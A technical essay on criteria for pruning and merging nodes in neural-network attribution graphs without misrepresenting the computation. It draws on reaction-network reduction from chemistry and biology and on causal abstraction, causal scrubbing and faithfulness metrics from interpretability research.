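# Criteria for Simplifying Neural Circuit Graphs Without Misrepresenting the Computation

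## Attribution graphs, reaction networks and the ways both are simplified

An attribution graph maps the internal steps a language model took to produce a particular output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, compute these graphs to find out, for example, how a model adds two numbers or why it refuses a request. Even for a short prompt, the raw graph is too large to read, so researchers delete most of it and group much of the rest. The smaller graph may no longer describe what the model did.

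Chemists and biologists have faced a similar problem for much longer. A detailed model of burning petrol, or of signalling inside a cell, may track hundreds or thousands of substances, and both fields have developed criteria for deciding which substances a model can leave out and how much error that introduces. No published work appears to have applied these criteria to attribution graphs. For now, the case for doing so rests on analogy, and is only as strong as the similarity between the two kinds of network.

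### Transformers, features and transcoders

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, and the attention pattern determines how much each position takes from the others. The MLP works on one position at a time and passes the list through neurons, which each compute a weighted sum and apply a nonlinear function to it. The model also rescales the numbers along the way, a step called normalisation. The final list yields a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

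Single neurons make poor units of explanation, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Part of the reason, according to Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, is probably that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second, larger set of units to do the neurons' work. A transcoder takes in what an MLP takes in and learns to reproduce what the MLP puts out, while a penalty keeps nearly all of its units at zero on any given token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models choose words in advance, defines it this way:

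z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, h′ is its output, z is the list of unit activations, and f is a function that sets weak activations to zero. The W's and b's are learned in training. Researchers call the units features, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a sum ending in 5, though someone has to judge what that thing is from the texts that activate the feature.

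There is some doubt about how much features differ from neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) counted the features that are close to being single neurons in attribution graphs from nine open-source transcoders. Their share reached 40% or more in late layers for eight of the nine. This doesn't affect the graph's arithmetic, but it means some of the new units are nearly the same as the neurons they replace.

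The attribution graphs in common use today originate with *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in this transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder had only features in the first layer. Much of the simplification therefore happens before anyone draws a graph, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that if the model does compute through such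 a chain, the cross-layer version hides it. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) changes how the active features are distributed across layers and routes more of the computation through features than three competing designs.

### Building the graph for one prompt

Replacing all the MLPs with the features produces a replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly. On an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' best version chose the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add a constant error term at each layer and position for whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. The patched model matches the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt, and the error terms and fixed values each hide part of the mechanism.

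What the patching buys is linearity. With attention and normalisation constant, and with features standing in for the MLPs, everything that happens between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition. The graph has four types of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features (one node for each feature at each position), the error terms, and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

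A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) the linear weight between the two, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Token and error nodes have no activation, so their own vectors take its place. A feature's input before its threshold is then the sum of its incoming edges, apart from any constant bias:

h(t) = Σ A(s→t), over all sources s

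*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also takes images as input, points out that this identity is exact for the patched copy. If h(t) exceeds the threshold, the feature is active and passes its value on. Otherwise the feature is zero and has no node in the graph.

For example, Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" shows Claude 3.5 Haiku reaching the answer, 95, by parallel routes. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds features for a sum ending in 5. Another combines approximate values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum near 92. Both routes feed the features for 95.

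The pair feature in the middle is necessary because, under the sum rule, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature that read both numbers directly would add one term from the first number to one from the second. Its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 would therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two inputs cleared the threshold, at least one of the other two would as well, so the feature would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6.

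To test the graph against the real model, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although the same reasoning, applied to 6+6, would predict 92. They advise against overinterpreting such digits.

The full graphs are far larger than this account suggests, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning routine, which ranks nodes by their influence on the output, typically cuts the nodes about tenfold and the edges about 500-fold, but this often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Pruned graphs of an image generator are similar in size. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a median of 310 nodes for targets in the part of the network that handles the image, and 493 for targets in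 the part that handles the text. Researchers then group related features by hand into supernodes to produce a diagram that fits on a page.

### Reaction networks

A reaction network is a list of chemical species together with the reactions that turn some of them into others. Take a constructed network with two reactions, A → B and B → C. By the law of mass action, a reaction runs at a rate proportional to the concentrations of whatever it consumes. With a, b and c for the concentrations and k₁ and k₂ for the constants of proportionality,

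da/dt = −k₁a

db/dt = k₁a − k₂b

dc/dt = k₂b

These equations and the starting concentrations determine the concentrations at every later time. Snowden, van der Graaf and Tindall (2017), in *Methods of Model Reduction for Large-Scale Biological Systems*, write any such network as dx/dt = S v(x, p). The vector v lists the reaction rates, here k₁a and k₂b, which depend on the concentrations x and the constants p. The stoichiometry matrix S has a row for each species and a column for each reaction, and each entry is the amount of the species that the reaction makes or uses up. In the example, the columns are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). When two species must meet to react, the rate contains the product of their concentrations, which makes the equations nonlinear.

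Real networks are larger. GRI-Mech 3.0, a standard model of methane burning in air, has 53 species and 325 reactions (*Solving multiscale dynamical systems by deep learning*, 2024). A model of a gasoline substitute from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has 1,389 species and 10,734 reactions. Simulating how such a fuel flows and burns takes too much computation with a network that size, which is the main reason combustion chemists reduce their networks. In *Skeletal Reaction Models for Gasoline Surrogate Combustion*, Liu, Babaee and colleagues (2025) cut the gasoline model to 679 species with errors of about 1% in quantities such as ignition delay and flame speed, and to 494 species with errors below 10%.

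Biologists also want to save computing time and fit parameters to scarce data, but Snowden and colleagues put more weight on understanding. Computers can now simulate most of the field's models in full, but a full simulation may not help a person understand the system. Snowden and colleagues describe how modellers reduced one model of a cell-signalling pathway from eleven variables to five. The modellers could write down a solution to the smaller model but not to the larger one, and from it they learned that a certain inhibitor protein regulates the pathway only when the system is far from its steady state.

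Interpretability researchers face the same problem as the biologists, but to a greater degree. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, computing a graph took between a few seconds and a minute or two, depending on the model. Reading a graph takes much more effort. Even with pruning, supernodes and an interactive viewer, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

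### Dropping, elimination and merging

A simplifier can do three things to a node, and the A → B → C network is enough to show how they differ. In this example, k₁ is 1 per second, k₂ is 100 per second, and only A is present at the start.

Dropping a node deletes its effect too. Dropping B removes both reactions, since each involves B, so A never changes and no C forms. Yet B always makes up less than 1% of the material, so anyone ranking species by quantity would have dropped it first. Liu and colleagues also drop species, but they rank them by how strongly their reactions affect the outcome. Chemists call a network with species removed a skeletal mechanism.

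Elimination removes the node and reroutes its effect through the nodes that remain. B breaks down so fast that its production and consumption nearly balance. Setting db/dt to zero gives b = k₁a/k₂. Substituting this into the third equation gives dc/dt = k₁a, so A now turns directly into C. The total amount of material is constant, so the error in c equals the b that the reduced model leaves out, which is less than 1% of the starting A. If both constants were 1, the error would reach 37%. Setting db/dt to zero is called the quasi-steady-state approximation, which Briggs and Haldane made famous when they reduced a four-equation model of an enzyme to one equation. *A model reduction method for biochemical reaction networks* applies a similar balance of inflow and outflow to whole complexes, the combinations of species that enter or leave a reaction together.

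Merging replaces several nodes with one that stands for their sum or some other combination. If P is the sum of B and C, its concentration grows at exactly the rate k₁a, whatever the value of k₂. Merging A and B works less well because their sum shrinks at the rate k₂b, and the sum alone does not determine b. The merged equation therefore needs an assumption about how the total divides between A and B. Even an exact merger loses the differences between the merged nodes. Liu and colleagues object to merging isomers, molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement, because isomers can react differently. Still, the reduction in model size can be large. They cite a reduction of the gasoline model that combined dropping, merging and elimination, and left 97 species for one set of operating conditions and 79 for another.

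Dropping, eliminating and merging nodes all make sense for an attribution graph as well. In a made-up example, one token gives feature F an input of 3 and another gives it 1, so F has an activation of 4. F's weight to the output is 0.5, which makes its edge 2. The first token also contributes 1 directly, so the output's total input is 3. Dropping F reduces that total to 1. Eliminating F replaces its edge with direct contributions from the tokens, found by multiplying each of F's inputs by its outgoing weight. The first token then contributes 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the second 0.5, so the total is still 3. Merging F with another feature means adding their activations, which loses nothing if both features have the same weight to every later node. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning routine drops nodes, and their supernodes merge them, but the routine does not use elimination.

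Elimination would keep the totals right, but only while F stays above its threshold. In the graph for 36+59, eliminating the pair feature could also connect the digits 6 and 9 directly to "the sum ends in 5". Every number would still be correct for that prompt, but the graph would misrepresent how the model adds, because no feature could determine the sum's last digit from the digits alone.

### Where the two kinds of network differ

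A reaction network describes change over time, while an attribution graph records a single pass from input to output. All the edges in an attribution graph point forward, so no node can act back on itself. A model makes a new pass for each token it writes, and each pass has its own graph. Reaction networks often contain loops, where a slow reaction can decide the outcome. For example, if A and B turn into each other quickly while B slowly turns into C, the slow reaction looks negligible beside the fast ones. But deleting it would keep the material in the loop forever, when in fact all of it ends up as C. In *Reduction of dynamical biochemical reaction networks in computational biology*, Radulescu, Gorban and colleagues (2012) forbid the deletion in such cases. They merge A and B into one species and multiply the slow reaction's rate constant by B's share of the total amount of A and B. The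 resulting network need not be a subgraph of the original. This failure cannot occur in an attribution graph because nothing builds up over time, although many small edges into one node can still add up to a large input.

The numbers on the edges also mean different things. A rate constant stays the same when the mixture changes, but an edge weight in an attribution graph applies to one prompt, because a different prompt brings other active features and attention patterns. Liu and colleagues could therefore build one reduced mechanism from eleven sets of starting conditions, while a pruned attribution graph describes a single input. Some biochemical reductions are nearly as local, since the method that balances complexes may need a different reduced model when the network goes through a different event. Concentrations cannot fall below zero, but attribution edges can be negative, so two large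 ones may cancel.

Finally, a chemist can run a reduced mechanism and compare it with the detailed mechanism it is meant to match. An attribution graph already describes a stand-in for the model, so someone could simplify the graph without any loss and still be wrong about the model.

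## What it means for a simplified graph to preserve a computation

A researcher who prunes an attribution graph and reports that it still explains the output could mean one of four things. The weakest claim is that the smaller graph gives the same output as the model on one prompt. A broader claim is that the outputs agree on a stated set of inputs. A stronger claim is that they would still agree if someone changed a part inside the model and the matching part of the graph. The strongest claim is that the graph reaches the output through the same intermediate steps as the model.

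A toy network, adapted from a worked example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), shows how these claims come apart. The input x is 0 or 1, and two features, A and B, both copy it. The next node adds them, T = A + B, and the output Y is 1 if T is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Here are four constructed simplifications:

- "Y is always 1" is right when x = 1 and wrong when x = 0.
- "Y = A", which drops B, is right for both inputs. But if someone holds A at 0 while x = 1, the network still outputs 1 because of B, and the simplified version outputs 0.
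- "Y = A + B − P, where P = A × B" is right for every combination of A and B, including those that only arise when someone sets them by hand. Yet it contains a step, P, that the network does not have.
- "S = 2x, and Y is 1 if S is at least 1" merges A and B into their sum. It is coarser than the network, but each of its steps corresponds to something the network does.

An unpruned attribution graph meets the weakest claim by construction because it includes error terms and freezes attention. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee the same mechanism. They compare the patched copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it farther away. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the copy and the model respond to perturbations of their internal parts. In their experiments, the model's responses were mostly consistent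 with the graphs in direction and kind.

Testing a model on more inputs does not show how it computes its outputs. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour around a given input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that LIME gives identical explanations for any two models that behave identically, even if their internal computations differ.

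### Sufficiency, completeness and minimality

The standard criteria for circuits come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, the right next word after "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" is "Anna", the name that isn't repeated. The paper reports a circuit of 26 attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

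Their score, F, is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. For the full model M it is 3.56. To score a circuit C, they replace every head outside it with that head's average activation on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They then ask three things of the circuit, using K for a set of its nodes and C∖K for the circuit without them:

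- **Sufficiency**, which they call faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness**: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every K, so the circuit and the model still match after losing the same parts.
- **Minimality**: for every node v in C, there is some K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially.

If removing a component of the toy network means setting it to 0, A alone is sufficient. It isn't complete, because removing A leaves an empty circuit, while the full network still works through B. A and B together are complete. They are also minimal in this sense, because the output depends entirely on A once B is removed, even though a circuit half the size is sufficient.

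GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A naive circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46, or 13%. Judged by sufficiency alone, the naive circuit would have looked better. Knocking out random sets of heads, or whole classes of them, showed that it was incomplete. The 26-head circuit passed those tests, but a greedy search for the most damaging K found sets for which circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. There are too many subsets to test them all, so a good completeness result depends partly on how thoroughly someone searched for failures.

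These criteria all involve switching parts off and measuring the output, so they show which parts matter but not what those parts do. The version of the toy network with the invented step P would pass, since it responds correctly to the removal of A, B or both. Mechanistic faithfulness also covers how the other internal parts respond, and it applies to changes of any size. But it doesn't require completeness. Someone who reports only that T rises by 1 when A rises by 1 has described the mechanism correctly but left out half of it.

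### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns the claim about intermediate steps into a condition that researchers can check. Beckers and Halpern gave the main definitions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), and Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover features spread over many neurons. It compares a detailed model L with a simpler model H. One map, τ, translates each state of L into a state of H, and another, ω, translates interventions. H is an exact description of L under these maps if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

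τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

Here L_I is the detailed model with the intervention in place, and Solve computes the values of all the variables. Intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. A constructive abstraction also assigns each variable of H its own group of variables in L. The groups cannot overlap, though some variables in L can belong to none. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that without such an assignment, the two models can agree under interventions while it remains unclear which variables in L correspond to each variable of H.

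Merging A and B into their sum meets the condition. In the toy network, setting A to 0 and B to 1 makes Y equal 1, and so does setting the merged node to 1. The other combinations also match. Now suppose B counts double, so Y is 1 exactly when A + 2B is at least 2. A and B are always equal on real inputs, so their sum still predicts Y perfectly. But if A and B are set separately, a sum of 1 could come from A alone, which gives Y = 0, or from B alone, which gives Y = 1. No rule based on the sum can cover both cases, so the merger fails. The condition for exactly merging chemical species has the same form.

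A merged graph can be exact and still not show what one member of the group does. Setting A while B varies does not determine their sum, so ω cannot map that intervention to one on the merged node.

Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to build any such simplification. Marginalisation removes a variable and links its causes directly to its effects, as elimination does. A variable merge combines several variables into one. A value merge treats several values of a variable as the same, for instance by recording only which of two numbers is larger. Dropping a node produces a different model unless the node made no difference, so it is not one of the three operations.

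Marginalisation keeps the removed variable's rule, including any thresholds, inside the new rule. But an attribution graph can represent only linear contributions, so eliminating the pair feature from the 36+59 graph would misrepresent the addition.

Few simplifications will meet the condition exactly. For the rest, Geiger and colleagues measure the distance between the two sides of the equation over a chosen probability distribution of interventions, then summarise the distances in a single statistic such as the average. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the maximum distance instead. The choice matters even in simple arithmetic. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples approximates addition with a model that handles only multiples of ten, and its average error is 4.5. If the approximation rounds both numbers down before adding, the error is 10 when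 the units digits carry and 0 otherwise. No case then has the average error, and fewer than half have the maximum error of 10.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, uses a similar idea to test a hypothesis that pairs parts of a model with the steps of a simpler computation. If the hypothesis is right, swapping certain activations should not reduce the model's performance. For example, if one part only checks whether the first number in the input exceeds 3, its activations on inputs starting with 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take their activations from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes every swap that the hypothesis permits, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

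Random swaps can reveal errors that zeroing misses. In the toy network, "Y = A" implies that B is irrelevant. Setting B to 0 never changes the output, so that test finds no error. Causal scrubbing would give B its value from a random input. If inputs of 0 and 1 are equally common, x is 0 half the time, and in half of those cases B is set to 1, which flips the output and makes the simplification wrong a quarter of the time overall.

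Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. A broad hypothesis about which heads matter, combined with details of how two of them work, recovered 88% of the performance. Adding details about the third head lowered this to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more ways to fail. On induction, where a model continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, the standard explanation recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow through more routes raised this to 86%.

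A high score doesn't prove a hypothesis. The test only checks whether the model and the hypothesis sort inputs into the same groups, so it cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also miss parts of the model that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply, because removing those parts helps on inputs where the rule works. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later described the main contribution as negative results about interpretability, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Explanations of toy networks have done better. In the same discussion, another researcher reported that a hand-built version of the test largely supported the published account of how a small network does modular arithmetic.

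### When a description can fit any network

Causal abstraction can become a worthless condition if the map between model and description is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any invertible function to transform each layer's activations before the description's variables are read off. They prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs it, under five assumptions: the possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every output remains reachable from every layer, the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and the network solves the task.

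The proof works because each layer's activations identify the input. An unrestricted map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do on that input and set the activations to values that produce the required output, so the map performs the computation that the description attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the name-completion task Wang and colleagues used. They ran a model on one sentence, replaced part of its transformed activations with values from a second sentence, and counted how often the output matched the algorithm's prediction. With sufficiently complex maps, the match reached 100% in language models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

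Some replies come from Sutter and colleagues themselves. Their theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and they describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Their learned maps had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new material catches some false fits. Another reply is to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) ties the issue to which operations on the network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It also reports that, at the time, researchers knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, which makes linear maps a reasonable default.

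Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations of the activations avoided some of these errors but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map. The paper recommends using flexible maps where necessary and then checking whether the pathways they find are real.

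Attribution graphs are less exposed to this problem, because training fixes the features before anyone proposes an explanation, and adding up a few activations is a very restricted map. But researchers still have plenty of freedom in choosing which features to group and what to call them, and the theorem does not rule out misleading choices.

### More than one valid explanation

Even with strict limits on the map, several explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. When they instead started from two candidate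 algorithms, they found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every intervention test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different one.

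These are toy networks, and the evidence from larger models is more mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of the same problem in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

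*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a reason to expect that different circuits can produce the same prediction. If the output is approximately a sum of contributions from many edges, there are so many possible subsets of edges that some will have nearly the same total despite sharing few edges. Those subsets give the same prediction as long as the model scores its answer well above the others. An attribution graph has this additive form, so the argument plausibly applies to it, although *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats the question as open for circuits made of features.

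Whether this matters depends on what the simplified graph is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that does so reliably. A chemist can likewise use any skeletal mechanism that predicts the flame speed correctly. But a researcher who claims to describe how the model works needs evidence against the alternatives, which matching outputs don't provide. More kinds of intervention can help. In the two-path example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, A and B tie for the smallest circuit, but interventions on single components favour keeping both.

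### What an error claim has to name

Any claim that a simplification is accurate can be written in one line. For a target quantity Q, a domain D, a distance d and a tolerance ε,

summary over D of d(Q_full, Q_simplified) ≤ ε

where the summary might be an average or a maximum. If any of these is missing, the claim has no definite meaning.

The **target quantity** is what the simplification has to preserve. Wang and colleagues use the difference between the logits of two names. Adding the same amount to both logits would leave this difference unchanged but change how likely the model is to choose either name over every other word. A circuit that preserves the difference may therefore get the probabilities wrong.

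The **domain of validity** is the set of inputs, and of interventions if the claim concerns internal parts, over which the claim holds. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, none of which repeated the correct name. When they added a sentence that did repeat it, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Some heads in the circuit also attended to the extra occurrence, which the original analysis did not cover.

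The **error measure** includes the distance, the way of summarising it and, for a circuit, what replaces the missing parts. Wang and colleagues compare two averages, so a circuit that scored 2 too high on half the sentences and 2 too low on the other half would appear perfect. The replacement method can matter as much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports Miller and colleagues' finding that seemingly minor changes in how researchers remove components can greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness score.

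The **tolerance** is the largest error acceptable for the intended use. Liu and colleagues' larger gasoline mechanism is more accurate than their smaller one, but which is the right size depends on how accurate the ignition delay has to be. The name-completion circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2's score, which may be enough to identify the main heads involved but would be weak evidence that nothing else in the model affects the answer.

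## Errors already in the graph before anything is dropped

A pruning rule works on the attribution graph alone, without reference to the language model. The most it can reliably do is preserve that graph, mistakes included. Write M for the model, R for the unpruned graph, P for the pruned graph and S for the version with nodes merged into supernodes. For a target quantity Q and a distance d,

d(Q_M, Q_S) ≤ d(Q_M, Q_R) + d(Q_R, Q_P) + d(Q_P, Q_S)

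The three terms on the right are the replacement, dropping and merging errors. The bound follows from applying the triangle inequality twice. It holds for single inputs and for averages and maxima over a domain, provided that every term uses the same quantity, inputs and interventions.

The distance also has to obey the triangle inequality. The absolute difference between two logits does, but squared error doesn't, because two errors of 1 in the same direction add up to 2, and 2 squared is more than 1 + 1. KL divergence, a common measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, doesn't either. It must also be possible to compute Q from the simplified graph, which rules out a diagram of labelled boxes with no rule for getting from one box to the next.

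In a constructed example, switching off a feature lowers the model's logit by 2.0. The unpruned graph predicts a fall of 1.5, the pruned graph 1.4 and the merged graph 1.6. The unpruned graph is therefore off by 0.5, pruning changes the prediction by 0.1 and merging changes it by 0.2. These sum to a bound of 0.8, but the merged graph is off by only 0.4 because some of the errors cancel. A researcher who compared the merged graph only with the unpruned one would find an error of 0.1.

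The replacement error in the output is zero by construction on the graph's own prompt. This isn't guaranteed on other prompts, because the error terms are specific to the original one, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out. It also isn't guaranteed when someone intervenes on the model's internal parts.

### What the features fail to reconstruct

The 50% match between Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model and its replacement without error terms comes from a hard test. The test included only prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy tokens, and each layer of the replacement model received the imperfect output of the layers before it. The average reconstruction error on the original model's own activations was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

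These averages can hide large differences between layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* measures the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Its best transcoder for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, leaves 27% unexplained. In a version with the same number of active features in every layer, 5–12% was unexplained in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting that number vary by layer lowered the unexplained variance in those middle layers by less than two percentage points.

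Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. In the same experiments, doubling the number of features cut the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes tested, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

Unexplained variance is an imperfect guide to errors in the output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons in each layer and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. This reconstructed activations less accurately than transcoders did, but the resulting predictions were closer to the original model's. The linear map was trained partly to match those predictions, which gave the neurons some advantage. Still, some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to make little difference to the model's output.

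On unusual text, the graph can be missing the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no inputs, so they could not trace where the refusal features came from.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much through error nodes. Both start by removing the signs from the edges and scaling each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1:

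Â(v,u) = |A(u→v)| / Σ |A(u′→v)|, over all sources u′

B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

The entry B(t,v) is node v's influence score, and it adds up all the paths from v to the output t. It equals the probability that a random walk passes through v, where the walk starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its scaled weight. Every walk ends at a node without inputs, which is either a prompt token or an error node.

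The **replacement score** is the probability that the walk ends at a token:

replacement = Σ B(t,e), over all token nodes e

The **completeness score** gives partial credit. For each feature, and for the output itself, let f(v) be the share of its input that comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes. Then

completeness = Σ B(t,v) f(v) / Σ B(t,v), over all features v and the output t, with the output's own weight set to 1

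Suppose a graph's output gets 75% of its input from one feature and 25% from an error node, and that feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node. The graph's completeness score is 0.75, and its replacement score is 0.75², or about 0.56. With a chain of four such features instead of one, completeness is still 0.75, but replacement falls to 0.75⁵, or about 0.24.

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". A cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two kinds left about the same share to error nodes at each step, but the per-layer graphs have longer paths. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. As a rough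 check, 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40 and 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60, close to the reported replacement scores. Most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage in replacement score on the "telephone" example could therefore come from its shorter paths, which are an improvement only if the model's own computation is that short.

More recent scores are at least as high, although they can't be compared directly because the models and prompts differ. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports averages of 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on the smaller models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

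Using more features can also raise the scores. Of the four transcoder designs that *Cross-Layer TopK* compares, the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, partly because it had the most active features per token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that a graph that keeps every neuron has a replacement score of 1, but such a graph would be no easier to understand than the model. Neither score is a distance between outputs, so 1 minus the replacement score can't be used as the replacement error in the bound. Both scores are also calculated with the features and the fixed attention patterns taken as given.

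### Fixed attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, and the interesting part is how the model finds the right earlier word. Ameisen and colleagues' graph has strong edges from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Their graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases, even though every edge is numerically right.

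Pruning can make this worse. If a word affects only where attention goes, the graph has no edge for that effect, so a rule based on influence will rank the word too low. For example, when a model had to complete the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" had minimal influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think its main contribution was probably to the attention patterns.

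This gap has narrowed since. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the score that a head gives to a pair of positions. One position, the query, is looking for information, and the other, the key, may supply it. Before the head turns its scores into shares that add up to 1, the score is x_qᵀ W x_k, where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If each residual stream is a sum of feature vectors v with activations a, then

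score = Σ a(i) a(j) v(i)ᵀ W v(j), over query features i and key features j

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each pair of features has its own contribution to the score. Kamath and colleagues also record how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, to show which scores matter.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. In the multiple-choice case, the important heads favoured positions with "correct answer" features, and changing those features changed the model's answer. It remained unclear how the model computed these features, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other positions.

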